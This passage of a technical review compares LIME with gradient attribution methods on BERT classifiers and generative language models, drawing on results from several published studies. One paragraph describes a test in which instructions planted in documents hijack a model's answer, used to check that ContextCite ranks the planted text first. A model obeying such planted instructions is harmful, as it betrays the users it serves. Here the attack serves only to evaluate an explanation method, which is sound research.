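p = (1 + number of randomised copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 copies reaches the trained network's score, p is 1/21 = 0.048. If three of 100 copies reach it, p is 4/101 = 0.040.

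The paper's experiments test probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from a network's internal activations. Probes on every layer of BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than guessing, but on no layer did they do significantly better than probes on 100 randomly initialised copies of BERT. Word embeddings carry a lot of information even before training, and some of it survives a pass through random layers. The paper doesn't test LIME. For scores of the kind LIME produces, it cites earlier work by Adebayo and colleagues, who found that maps of important pixels can still look plausible after the network's weights have been randomised.

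For LIME, the choice of T matters a great deal. Deleting words may hardly change an untrained classifier's output, so any list for the trained model, even a random one, could beat the untrained copies on comprehensiveness. The paper suggests using the correlation between the explanation's weights and the actual effects of interventions, which doesn't depend on the size of the effects. But LIME might legitimately score well on an untrained network too, because a random network is still a function of its input and a surrogate may describe it accurately.

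A failed null test means that the score can't support a claim about what the model learned, but it doesn't prove that LIME is unfaithful. Comparing the word lists is often more informative. If LIME lists the same words for the trained and the untrained network, the list probably reflects the text or the way LIME removes words. Pham and colleagues' test with a random final layer revealed this problem in Input Marginalization.

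Randomising a network requires access to its weights, but someone who can only send queries can still compare LIME's list with random lists of the same length. Suppose that deleting LIME's five words lowers the predicted probability by 0.40, and that 2 of 99 random sets of five words lower it by at least as much. Then p = (2 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.03. This shows that LIME's list is better than chance at finding words whose removal matters, but the comparison still has the deletion test's other faults.

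## Surrogate or gradient: the evidence from fine-tuned classifiers

The claim that gradients explain transformers more faithfully than surrogates do is based on one 2020 study of BERT. In three other comparisons of LIME and gradients from 2019 to 2021, all on classifiers built from BERT, LIME ranked first twice and second once. These results conflict less than they seem to, because "gradients" covers several methods of very different quality. On BERT, the only methods that outperformed LIME were gradient scores that don't show whether a word supports or opposes the prediction.

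### The 2020 study

Atanasova and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier: BERT; a convolutional network (CNN), which looks at short windows of neighbouring words; and an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in order. They trained each kind from five random seeds on each of three datasets: e-SNLI, film reviews averaging 835 tokens, and tweets labelled for sentiment. They compared LIME with two other methods that remove words: occlusion, which replaces one token at a time, and a sampling estimate of Shapley values. They also compared it with three methods that use gradients: the plain gradient, Input×Gradient and Guided Backpropagation, a variant that blocks negative gradients at certain units. They did not test Integrated Gradients.

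They measured faithfulness by the area under a deletion curve (lower is better), masking another 10% of the tokens at each step and recording the classifier's F1 score. These are the main scores for BERT, with standard deviations over the five seeds:

| Method | e-SNLI | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 56.1 ± 0.7 | 49.3 ± 1.9 | 56.5 ± 2.4 |
| LIME | 48.1 ± 10.8 | 59.0 ± 13.7 | 42.2 ± 7.9 |
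| Input×Gradient, L2 norm | 37.1 ± 2.3 | 50.2 ± 8.9 | 37.0 ± 2.7 |
| Input×Gradient, mean | 57.0 ± 1.9 | 64.5 ± 8.7 | 55.5 ± 2.6 |
| Plain gradient, L2 norm | 38.0 ± 2.2 | 49.1 ± 9.2 | 39.3 ± 3.1 |
| Occlusion | 55.2 ± 3.8 | 69.0 ± 6.2 | 52.2 ± 4.3 |

Input×Gradient with the L2 norm beat LIME on all three datasets. On film reviews, even the best gradient score only matched random, so that result is evidence against LIME but not for gradients. LIME was clearly better than random on the other two datasets, with 42% of the gradient's improvement over random on e-SNLI and 74% on tweets.

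The differences are also uncertain. If we treat the two sets of five scores as independent, LIME's deficit is 2.2 times its standard error on e-SNLI, 1.2 times on film reviews and 1.4 times on tweets. None of these reaches the threshold of about 2.5 standard errors at which chance becomes an unlikely explanation with so few seeds. A paired comparison might have been more decisive, because both methods explained the same five classifiers. LIME also scored lower on all three datasets, which is some evidence that the deficit is real.

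The study's evidence against LIME is much stronger for the older architectures than for transformers, although people usually cite its transformer results. For the CNN, LIME scored 56.2 on e-SNLI and 65.8 on tweets, while Input×Gradient with the L2 norm scored 31.6 and 35.9, and all standard deviations were below 4. For the LSTM, the gaps ranged from 8 to 18 points.

#### Signed and unsigned scores

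Averaged Input×Gradient did worse than LIME on every dataset, although it uses the same gradients as the winning version, which takes the L2 norm instead of the mean. The L2 norm discards the sign of a word's score, while the mean keeps it, as do LIME, occlusion and the Shapley estimate. In all nine combinations of architecture and dataset, every method that discards the sign beat every method that keeps it. The results therefore divide more cleanly between unsigned and signed scores than between gradients and surrogates.

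This depends on the code having taken absolute values before averaging the plain gradient. It probably did, because the plain gradient scored almost the same with the mean as with the L2 norm (37.98 and 38.01 on e-SNLI). Guided Backpropagation supports this reading. It changes how gradients pass through ReLUs, units that BERT doesn't have, so for BERT it should amount to the plain gradient. On e-SNLI it did score the same with the L2 norm (38.01), but with the mean it scored 53.4, close to random, as one would expect if positive and negative coordinates cancelled.

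It is odd that signs should hurt, because if a method's signs are right, the words that support the correct class are removed first and accuracy should fall sooner. Occlusion scores a word by how much the output changes when only that word is removed. The first steps of the test measure nearly the same thing, yet occlusion did no better than random on e-SNLI. Perhaps the effects of single words predict little once many others are missing. The signs or classes may also have been handled incorrectly. The study did not test a ranking of LIME's words by absolute weight, which would have shown how much of the gradient's lead came from ignoring signs.

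#### How many perturbed texts LIME had

The reported amounts of computation suggest that LIME may have used far too few perturbed texts in some of these experiments. For BERT, a LIME explanation took about 4 times as much computation as a gradient on e-SNLI, 570 times as much on tweets and 750 times as much on film reviews. Text length can't explain the increase from 4 to 570, because tweets are shorter than e-SNLI's sentence pairs.

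Occlusion queries the model once per token, so its compute can be used to estimate how many perturbed texts LIME used. On e-SNLI, LIME used 38% as much compute as occlusion. This implies about one perturbed text per token or about one for every three tokens, depending on whether the three classes shared their queries. The average pair has 27 tokens, so LIME would have had to estimate 27 weights from 30 texts or fewer, while the library's default is 5,000. Sampling noise would then have been at least 13 times its level at the default, which could account for LIME's large standard deviation on e-SNLI.

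The tweet results fit this explanation. For BERT, LIME used 48 times as much compute as occlusion and came within about 5 points of the gradient. For the CNN, it used about as much compute as occlusion and scored worse than random. But on the film reviews LIME used a lot of compute for all three architectures and still did worse than the gradient each time, so a shortage of samples cannot fully explain its results. The compute figures are also erratic enough that some may be wrong.

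#### The average over five properties

The study measured five properties of explanations. These were faithfulness, agreement with words that people had marked, how well an explanation predicts the model's confidence, and two kinds of consistency: whether models that process a text similarly get similar explanations, and whether texts that a model processes similarly get similar explanations. LIME had the highest average over all five properties for BERT on e-SNLI (0.809, against 0.796 for Input×Gradient with the L2 norm) and for the CNN on tweets. Gradient methods had the highest average in the other seven cases.

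LIME's first place on e-SNLI is weak evidence of faithfulness. It did worse than the gradient on the masking test and on agreement with people (0.465 against 0.624), so its lead must come from the remaining properties. Atanasova and colleagues expected LIME to do well at predicting confidence, because its weights come from changes in confidence. Whether predicting confidence well should offset a worse masking score depends on what the explanation is for, which a plain average doesn't take into account.

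### Two deletion tests that LIME won

DeYoung and colleagues had already compared LIME with simple gradients and attention weights in their benchmark. Their main classifier passed BERT's output through an LSTM, and they fine-tuned only BERT's top two layers. In the next table, each cell gives comprehensiveness first (higher is better) and sufficiency second (lower is better). The task in FEVER is to judge whether a document supports a claim, and the task in CoS-E is to answer multiple-choice questions about common sense.

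| Dataset | LIME | Gradient | Attention | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.187 / 0.093 | 0.142 / 0.112 | 0.129 / 0.097 | 0.058 / 0.330 |
| FEVER | 0.212 / 0.014 | 0.059 / 0.136 | 0.037 / 0.122 | 0.034 / 0.122 |
| MultiRC | 0.213 / −0.079 | 0.077 / 0.064 | 0.036 / 0.052 | 0.029 / 0.081 |
| CoS-E | 0.223 / 0.143 | 0.124 / 0.226 | 0.080 / 0.217 | 0.072 / 0.224 |
| e-SNLI | 0.437 / 0.389 | 0.180 / 0.472 | 0.105 / 0.583 | 0.081 / 0.487 |

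LIME has the best value in every row on both measures. On e-SNLI, the dataset both studies used, LIME's comprehensiveness is five times that of random scores, which is hard to reconcile with the modest improvement over random that Atanasova and colleagues measured. For two datasets whose documents were too long for BERT, DeYoung and colleagues used an LSTM on simpler word vectors, and the results were mixed. The gradient had higher comprehensiveness on reports of medical trials (0.046 against 0.006), and LIME had much better sufficiency on yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages.

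On the film reviews, MultiRC and CoS-E, the gradient and the attention weights both agreed better than LIME did with the words that annotators had marked. Anyone who chose a method by its agreement with human annotations would therefore have picked one that did worse than LIME on deletion.

Hase and colleagues compared LIME with Integrated Gradients on ordinary BERT classifiers, with ten seeds per dataset and 500 test texts. These are their scores in percentage points, again with comprehensiveness first:

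| Dataset | LIME | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 82.2 / 20.0 | 34.0 / 43.8 |
| BoolQ | 52.0 / 2.2 | 16.8 / 20.8 |
| Evidence Inference | 47.6 / −16.1 | 26.5 / 1.2 |
| FEVER | 33.9 / −0.2 | 17.8 / 9.7 |
| MultiRC | 39.8 / −5.2 | 15.5 / 13.2 |

These margins are far larger than those in the 2020 study, and sampling noise can't explain them. LIME also won all ten comparisons again when Hase and colleagues repeated them on classifiers retrained with Counterfactual Training, which teaches a model to handle damaged text. If LIME's lists merely described how a model reacts to damaged text, they should have lost their advantage after this training. LIME's lead in comprehensiveness shrank by between 31 and 48%, so a good part of the original lead probably came from the models' reactions to unfamiliar input, but most of it did not.

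Hase and colleagues allowed LIME and Integrated Gradients 1,000 passes each through the model for every explanation and its evaluation. LIME used 996 of them on perturbed texts, and Integrated Gradients used 498 forward and 498 backward passes. On the dataset that took longest, 500 explanations at one length took 2.5 hours with LIME, 11 hours with Integrated Gradients and 2.5 minutes with the plain gradient. LIME is therefore slow compared with a single gradient, as is often said, but not compared with Integrated Gradients using a similar number of passes.

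Other choices in the experiment did favour LIME. LIME hid tokens by editing the attention mask, and the test removed them the same way. Hase and colleagues also computed Integrated Gradients from the predicted probability, which later proved a poor choice for BERT. For the plain gradient, they scored each word by summing its gradient's coordinates, which ranks words exactly as a mean does because the two differ only by a constant factor. The plain gradient's comprehensiveness of 7.1 on SNLI is therefore further evidence against signed averages, but it is not evidence about the L2 norm.

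Hase and colleagues also measured how far LIME's word lists fall short of the best possible ones. For 500 very short film-review sentences, they could try every combination of words. The best lists had an average comprehensiveness of 56.3, and LIME's had 52.4, or 93% of the maximum. The gap was larger on longer texts, where a search that starts from ten random lists and repeatedly swaps words in and out beat LIME by up to 20.8 points with the same number of queries. This search optimises comprehensiveness directly, so its higher scores don't show that its lists are more faithful in any other sense. But someone who only wants to know which words, once removed, would change a decision can search for them without a surrogate.

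### Planting a rule in the training data

Deletion tests share LIME's own method of removing words, so it would help to have a comparison that deletes nothing. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, provided one by planting rules in the training data, which told them in advance which words a classifier should rely on. They invented tokens that never occur in real text, such as #0 and #1, and used three kinds of rule:

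- Single token: #0 anywhere in the text means label 0, and #1 means label 1.
- Token in context: #0 and #1 decide the label only if another invented token is also present.
- Ordered pair: #0 and #1 both appear, and whichever comes first decides the label.

They created synthetic examples by inserting the tokens at random positions in real texts and changing the labels to fit the rule, then mixed these with the real examples. For the two-token rules, they also scattered single tokens through real examples without changing the labels, so that a classifier couldn't rely on just one token. To check that the classifiers had learned the rule, they tested them on texts whose labels followed it. Every classifier trained on the mixed data was right at least 99.7% of the time, while classifiers trained only on the real data did no better than chance.

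A good explanation should rank the planted tokens highest. The main measure, precision, is the share of the k planted tokens that appear among the top k words. If a rule uses two tokens and an explanation ranks one first and the other tenth, precision is 0.5. The next table averages precision over three datasets: SST-2, IMDB and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. LIME used 3,000 perturbed texts, and Integrated Gradients used the better baseline for each model.

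| Method | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: pair | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Input×Gradient, summed | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

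For BERT, the L2 norm of the gradient was almost perfect. LIME matched it on single tokens but fell behind on rules that need two tokens. No other gradient method came close to LIME. For the LSTM, the L2 norm did badly and LIME was about as good as Integrated Gradients, so a ranking of methods for one architecture can be useless for another. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because its residual connections let information bypass a layer.

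LIME's trouble with two-token rules is a serious problem for a sparse explanation. On IMDB reviews with the token-in-context rule, a reader would have needed to read to the 97th word of LIME's ranking, on average, to find both tokens. The L2 norm usually ranked them as the top two. A ten-word list from LIME would often have included only one of the tokens, which makes the rule look simpler than it is.

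In theory, LIME should give both words of a two-word rule equal weights that stand out from the rest, which is not quite what happened here. The classifier may have applied the rule differently to texts with half the words blanked out, for example by relying on #0 alone. LIME would then have correctly described the classifier's behavior on those texts but not on the intact review.

Bastings and colleagues also varied LIME's settings. With 100 perturbed texts instead of 3,000, its average precision for BERT fell from 0.83 to 0.68, while 1,000 texts were nearly as good as 3,000. The small amount of computation used for LIME on e-SNLI in the 2020 study therefore looks like a more serious problem. Replacing words with BERT's token for unknown words worked better than using the mask token in almost every setting, and both were better on average than deleting words. Bastings and colleagues attribute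 this to fine-tuning, which had exposed BERT to the unknown-word token but never to the mask token. Hase and colleagues' advice to use the mask token may therefore not hold for a classifier whose fine-tuning included another placeholder.

Integrated Gradients worked better for BERT when computed on the log odds than on the probability, with average precision of 0.65 versus 0.46 when the mask token was the baseline. Hase and colleagues used the same baseline with probabilities, so they probably understated how well the method can work. Even with log odds, it scored well below LIME's 0.83.

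Choosing the wrong way to reduce each token's gradient to a single score has misled researchers. Pezeshkpour and colleagues looked for single planted tokens in SST-2 with averaged gradients and found them only 12 to 13% of the time. Bastings and colleagues attribute this low rate to the averaging, because the L2 norm finds such tokens 99% of the time.

Planted tokens are unusually easy to find because they are new to the vocabulary, always determine the label, and resemble nothing else in the text. The spurious cues that real classifiers rely on are ordinary words weakly associated with a label, and the methods that are best at finding planted tokens may not be best at finding these. The test also doesn't measure whether a method can tell if a token counts for or against a label, which the L2 norm cannot show because it has no sign.

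### What has happened since 2021

Later work on classifiers has mostly examined LIME itself or proposed variants of it, and has done less to settle whether it is more faithful than gradient methods. In *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME*, Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues (2024) asked whether explanations improve as models grow. They applied LIME to four sizes of DeBERTaV3, a successor of BERT, with 22 to 304 million parameters. They left out gradient methods because adversarial changes to the input can easily disrupt them. This is a weak reason for preferring LIME, since a developer can also build a model that makes LIME's explanations misleading.

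They explained 100 texts from each of three datasets. MNLI poses the same kind of question as e-SNLI. Agreement with people is the Jaccard index between LIME's top words and the words that annotators marked, which MNLI doesn't have. Each cell gives the value for the smallest model and then for the largest:

| Dataset | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.878, 0.902 | 0.785, 0.823 | – |
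| e-SNLI | 0.920, 0.932 | 0.726, 0.778 | 0.282, 0.256 |
| CoS-E | 0.331, 0.378 | 0.304, 0.391 | 0.233, 0.230 |

Larger models were more accurate, but their explanations did not agree better with people. Heyen and colleagues infer that LIME's explanations to some extent do not match what the models do. This seems to contradict the rise in comprehensiveness, which would suggest that LIME is more faithful to larger models, so they doubt comprehensiveness.

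The inference holds only if more accurate models rely on words closer to the ones people mark, which the experiment doesn't test. If larger models improve by using evidence that people overlook, a perfectly faithful explanation would show no gain in agreement, or even a loss. Atanasova and colleagues likewise found that high faithfulness scores and high agreement with people did not reliably go together. Flat agreement is a result about plausibility and doesn't show how faithful LIME is.

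Even with that premise, there was little room for a gain. On e-SNLI, accuracy rose by only 1.2 percentage points from the smallest model to the largest, so the models may have used much the same words. There is also no reason to expect a model to follow the annotation rules. According to DeYoung and colleagues, annotators had to mark at least one word in each sentence when the sentences contradicted each other, but could mark words only in the second sentence when the pair was neutral. LIME's agreement with the annotations on e-SNLI was still about two and a half times the roughly 0.10 expected from random choice when each side marks a fifth of the words.

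The rise in comprehensiveness is no stronger evidence that LIME suits larger models. On MNLI and e-SNLI, the difference between the smallest and largest models is less than twice its standard error. On CoS-E it is about three times, but the larger model may have been more confident there to begin with, so its confidence could fall further. Heyen and colleagues also point out that, in tasks that compare sentences, a neutral pair usually stays neutral when its key words are removed, so comprehensiveness stays low even when LIME has found the right words.

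Newer comparisons with gradients use Integrated Gradients. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Polat and colleagues, 2026) compares Integrated Gradients with its own fluent version of LIME, but tests plausibility rather than faithfulness, and ordinary LIME scored so far below chance on two datasets that its deficit means little. *Comparing Explainable AI Techniques In Language Models* (Vicentini et al., 2026) compares LIME's explanations with those of Integrated Gradients for selected texts given to a Portuguese fake-news detector. Selected texts can show where the two methods differ, but not which describes the detector correctly.

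### The comparisons side by side

The next table lists the comparisons between LIME and gradients. Each range gives the smallest and largest margins across datasets. For the planted rules, the margins are differences in average precision over all nine combinations of rule and dataset.

| Study | Model | Test | LIME's opponent | Winner | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atanasova and colleagues | BERT | Masking, area under F1 curve | Input×Gradient, L2 norm | Gradient | 5.1–11.1 points |
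| Atanasova and colleagues | BERT | Masking, area under F1 curve | Input×Gradient, mean | LIME | 5.4–13.4 points |
| Atanasova and colleagues | CNN and LSTM | Masking, area under F1 curve | Input×Gradient, L2 norm | Gradient | 8.4–29.9 points |
| DeYoung and colleagues | BERT with LSTM | Comprehensiveness | Simple gradient | LIME | 0.045–0.257 |
| Hase and colleagues | BERT | Comprehensiveness | Integrated Gradients | LIME | 16–48 points |
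| Hase and colleagues | BERT, retrained on damaged texts | Comprehensiveness | Integrated Gradients | LIME | 8–32 points |
| Bastings and colleagues | BERT | Planted rules | Gradient, L2 norm | Gradient | 0.15 |
| Bastings and colleagues | BERT | Planted rules | Integrated Gradients | LIME | 0.18 |
| Bastings and colleagues | LSTM | Planted rules | Gradient, L2 norm | LIME | 0.25 |
| Bastings and colleagues | LSTM | Planted rules | Integrated Gradients | Gradient | 0.03 |
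| Mihaila and colleagues | BERT-style | Agreement with reference words (ROC-AUC) | Integrated Gradients | Gradient | 0.155–0.285 |

For BERT, the results of the faithfulness tests agree more than the papers' conclusions do. LIME lost to the L2 norm in the only two tests known to compare them, a masking test and a test with planted rules. It beat Integrated Gradients in both tests, and it also beat every averaged or summed gradient that kept its sign. The planted-rule test removes no words, so LIME's lead over Integrated Gradients in Hase and colleagues' experiment can't be due only to the test's resemblance to LIME.

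DeYoung and colleagues' result fits this pattern less well, since LIME beat a simple gradient. Their classifier had an LSTM between BERT and the output, and in the experiments with planted rules, the L2 norm of the gradient worked badly for LSTMs. If the cause is passing gradients back through an LSTM, it would have affected their classifier too. The way they reduced each gradient to one number may also have contributed.

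The L2 norm doesn't show whether a word raises or lowers the model's score. Someone with access to the model's weights can find this out by taking the ten words it ranks highest and masking each in turn, which needs only ten more queries. The result would no longer be a surrogate, and its ten numbers would not add up to a prediction for any other text, but the ranking would come from the method with the best record on BERT.

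This list still lacks the most informative experiment, which would compare the L2 norm with LIME on BERT, using at least 1,000 perturbed texts, removing the same tokens in the same way, and ranking LIME's words both with and without their signs. By Hase and colleagues' timings, 500 explanations would take a few hours on one graphics card. Bastings and colleagues recommend repeating their test for each new combination of task and model. That is better than adopting the method that did best in another study, because the order of the methods changed so completely between BERT and the LSTM.

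## Explaining generated text and models that can only be queried

A classifier returns a score for each class, but a chatbot that answers a question about a long document returns a paragraph. To explain that paragraph with a surrogate, a user has to turn it into a number, handle an input of thousands of tokens, and run a large model on every perturbed text.

### Turning an answer into a number

The surrogate is usually fitted to the probability that the model gives to its original answer when parts of the input are missing. The program feeds the model the perturbed input followed by the original answer, reads the probability of each answer token, and multiplies them, so the model doesn't have to generate new text. For an answer of normal length the product is tiny. Fifty tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.005, so people use the logarithm instead. At such small probabilities the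 log odds are almost the same as the log probability (−5.26 and −5.27 in this example).

This score depends on the wording as well as the content. If deleting a sentence makes the model more likely to write "Paris is the capital" than the original answer, "The capital is Paris", the log probability of the original answer falls even though both answers mean the same thing.

Some interfaces return only text. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, handle this by letting the model answer each perturbed input and scoring the new answer's similarity to the original answer. Of the text-only scores they tested, BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts by their embeddings, produced explanations closest to those from log probabilities. They still recommend log probabilities where available, because explanations based on them did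 well on every evaluation score they used.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues surveyed 88 machine-learning practitioners, who judged the BERTScore explanations more faithful than those based on log probabilities. They conclude that explanations may sometimes lose nothing when only the model's text is available. But the participants could not see what the model relied on, so the survey measured the explanations' plausibility rather than their faithfulness. Similarity scores can also miss small changes that matter. For example, "The contract allows early termination" and "The contract does not allow early termination" share nearly all their words. Another score from Monteiro Paes and colleagues uses a second model to judge whether one answer implies the other, which should suit such cases better.

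### ContextCite: a surrogate over sentences

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, fitted a sparse linear surrogate to the sentences of the material that a user supplies with a question. They were looking for the sentences that caused a statement, which may not be the ones that support it. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, no sentence supports the statement, but one of them caused it. The method works as follows:

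1. Split the context into d sentences.
2. Delete each sentence with a probability of one half, independently of the others. Repeat this n times.
3. For each shortened context, compute the probability of the original statement, given the question and whatever the answer said before that statement.
4. Convert the probabilities to log odds and fit a weighted sum of the sentences with the lasso. The weights are the scores.

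The fit weights every sample equally, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe as LIME with a uniform kernel, so there is no bandwidth to choose. The surrogate therefore describes how the model responds to shortened contexts in general, most of which lack about half the original sentences. The same samples serve for every statement in the answer, so explaining a second statement takes almost no extra computation.

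Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 32, 64, 128 or 256 samples, often fewer than there were sentences. Ordinary least squares cannot estimate weights for 98 sentences from 32 samples, but the lasso can if nearly all the weights are zero. When k of the d sentences matter, the number of samples needed grows roughly as k · log(d), so going from 100 sentences to 10,000 only doubles it. They checked that few sentences matter in news summaries and questions about Wikipedia articles, and found that only a few changed a statement's probability by a factor of two or more when removed. In one example, about the weather in Antarctica, two of the 98 sentences were mainly responsible for the answer, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of their separate effects.

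#### The tests

The main experiments used two models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, and up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: news articles to summarise (CNN DailyMail, 32 sentences on average), questions that require combining several documents (Hotpot QA, 42 sentences), and questions about whole Wikipedia articles (TyDi QA, 166 sentences). There were two measures. The top-k log-probability drop is

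log p(statement | full context) − log p(statement | context without the k highest-scored sentences)

for k = 1, 3 and 5. A drop of 4 means that the statement has become about 55 times less likely. The linear datamodeling score takes random sets of deletions, adds up the scores of the sentences that remain in each, and computes the rank correlation between these sums and the model's actual probabilities. Because it uses only ranks, doubling every weight would not change it.

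ContextCite had four main rivals:

- Leave-one-out deletes each sentence in turn and records the fall in log probability.
- The attention baseline adds up the attention that the statement's tokens pay to each sentence, averaged over all layers and heads.
- The gradient norm sums the absolute values of the gradient over all the embeddings in a sentence.
- Semantic similarity compares each sentence with the statement and never consults the model.

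With only 32 samples, ContextCite matched or beat all four alternatives on both measures, and more samples improved it further. Attention came close on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini. In a smaller test on Llama-3-70B, with two of the datasets and fewer alternatives, ContextCite with 32 samples again did best. Leave-one-out always gets the best possible score on the log-probability test at k = 1, because it picks the sentence whose removal has the largest effect. But it needs one pass per sentence, an average of 166 for TyDi QA.

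Both measures delete sentences, as ContextCite does when it collects samples. The datamodeling score also uses the same kind of random deletion, so it measures local fit. It puts the gradient norm, which has no sign and describes infinitesimal changes, at a particular disadvantage. The norm also tends to favour long sentences, because it adds up over tokens.

A test with hidden instructions is better evidence of faithfulness. Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted text in documents that made the model give a wrong or useless answer, so they knew what had caused it. ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. Some of the test sets were small (one had 20 handmade cases, another 22 successful attacks out of 1,000 attempts), and an instruction that takes over an answer is about as strong a cause as a sentence can be. The method sometimes ranked the planted text lower when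 it had changed the answer only slightly, as when it got the model to mention 10-ball in a description of a pool player.

#### Where it fails

Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the surrogate to have trouble when several sentences contain the same information. Suppose two sentences both state the answer, and the log odds are 4 if at least one is present and −2 if both are missing. With enough samples, the surrogate gives each a weight of about 3, although deleting either one alone changes nothing. If five sentences state the answer, each gets a weight of only about 0.4, and with 32 samples all five weights could be indistinguishable from noise. Leave-one-out does worse because it gives each sentence a weight of zero, even when there are only two.

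A generated statement can also depend on the context indirectly, through an earlier generated statement. If the model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old," the explanation of the second sentence holds the first fixed. The context passage that gives his birth year then gets little credit, although the age came from it. Explaining the two sentences together avoids this.

### Why sentences suit a weighted sum better than words

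When Cohen-Wang and colleagues used single words as units on DROP, a dataset of questions about paragraphs, the surrogate still matched or beat the other methods, but its datamodeling scores were lower. They suggest this is because an answer may depend on many separate words, which makes the true weights less sparse, and because words depend on each other more than sentences do.

The second reason seems more important. The words in "not good" interact, but a surrogate that treats the whole sentence as one unit never has to represent that interaction. Removing sentences also damages the input less than removing words. An article missing half its sentences still resembles a shorter, if disjointed, article, so Hase and colleagues' objection to unfamiliar inputs applies less here.

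The experiments with SPEX, the surrogate that includes interactions, allow a rough comparison. Kang and colleagues explained the answers of a small Llama model (3 billion parameters) with sentences as units on HotpotQA and words as units on DROP. The table gives the unweighted R² on random masks:

| Number of units | Sentences: LIME | Sentences: SPEX | Words: LIME | Words: SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
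| 8–15 | 0.38 | 0.87 | – | – |
| 16–31 | 0.39 | 0.67 | – | – |
| 32–63 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| 64–127 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| 128–255 | – | – | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| 256–511 | – | – | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| 512–1,023 | – | – | 0.46 | 0.55 |

For the same number of units, LIME fits better when the units are sentences (0.44 against 0.29, and 0.53 against 0.30). The tasks also differ, so the choice of unit may not explain the whole gap. DROP questions often involve counting or adding, which probably also creates interactions.

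Even with sentences as the units, LIME accounts for only about half of the variance at best. Each fit used between 16,000 and 43,000 masked texts, so a shortage of samples cannot be the reason. This result can be consistent with Cohen-Wang and colleagues' description of linear surrogates as "often quite faithful", because an R² of 0.5 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7. A surrogate can put most deletions in roughly the right order and still badly misestimate the size of their effects.

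### What interactions add, and how many queries they take

SPEX beats LIME in every row of the table, by 0.05 to 0.49. The gain is largest for inputs with few sentences and modest for the longest inputs.

The gain also depends on the number of queries. Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX, a successor to SPEX that needs fewer queries, with a lasso, using 2 to 8 times n · log₂(n) masked texts, where n is the number of units. For 100 sentences, that is between about 1,300 and 5,300 queries. ProxySPEX's fit was on average 15 to 25% better than the lasso's. They also used each surrogate to choose which units to remove to change the output most, and ProxySPEX's choices had over 20% more effect. But SPEX itself often failed to beat the lasso with this many queries. With only a few hundred queries, the plain weighted sum is probably the better choice.

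Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to investigate a mistake by GPT-4o mini. They described a runaway trolley heading away from five people, and added that pulling the lever might strain you if you hadn't stretched. They then asked whether it was true that you should not pull the lever, and the model wrongly answered "False" 92.1% of the time. SPEX found that "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley" jointly pushed the model towards the wrong answer. These words also appear in the well-known trolley problem, where the trolley heads towards the people, so the model may have been answering that problem instead.

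The small Llama model made the same mistake and was right only 11.8% of the time. For this model, SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the final sentence, about stretching. This was unexpected because the sentence gives another reason not to pull the lever. When Kang and colleagues deleted it, accuracy rose to 20.8%. Deleting text in this way is an easy and direct test of the explanation.

### Narrowing a long input

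Scoring every word at once is wasteful when a user needs to know which words mattered in a document of several thousand. MExGen, a framework by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, scores the sentences first, then splits only the most important ones into phrases or words and scores these together with the remaining sentences. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also changed LIME in two ways and called the result C-LIME (unrelated to the method of that name for continuous inputs). C-LIME sets the number of samples to a multiple of the number of units, for instance ten per unit, and removes only a few units in each sample so that the sample stays close to the original text.

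For a document of 100 sentences with 20 words each, scoring every word at ten samples per unit takes 20,000 samples. Scoring the sentences instead takes 1,000. Splitting the top three sentences into words then leaves 97 sentences and 60 words, and scoring these 157 units takes another 1,570 samples. The total is 2,570, about an eighth of the number needed to score every word.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested this on summaries and answers from three models with up to 20 billion parameters, by removing up to 20% of the tokens in order of importance and measuring the change in output. C-LIME beat PartitionSHAP, the SHAP library's default for text, by 3 to 39% across all five combinations of model and dataset, but beat leave-one-out by only 2 to 16%. Leave-one-out used the same mixture of units as C-LIME, so a good part of the improvement over PartitionSHAP may come from choosing sensible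 units, and less from the surrogate. In the survey, people showed no clear preference between explanations that used only sentences and those that also used phrases.

#### Letting a cheaper model do the narrowing

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Focus-LIME*, use a small proxy model for the first stage. Their examples are yes-or-no questions about legal contracts (CUAD) and scientific papers (Qasper), and one contract runs to 6,000 words. The proxy runs LIME on large units such as paragraphs, keeps the highest-scoring ones, splits them and repeats. Once few enough words remain, LIME runs on the target model, removing words only from the surviving passages and leaving the rest of the document intact. The next table gives the average fall in the answer's probability after deletion of the top 1 to 100 words:

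| Method | GPT-4o: CUAD | GPT-4o: Qasper | DeepSeek V3: CUAD | DeepSeek V3: Qasper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME on the whole document, 1,000 samples | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LIME on the proxy alone, 10,000 samples | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrowing without a proxy | 0.489 | 0.291 | 0.535 | 0.273 |
| Narrowing with a proxy (Qwen3-30B-A3B) | 0.481 | 0.287 | 0.524 | 0.287 |

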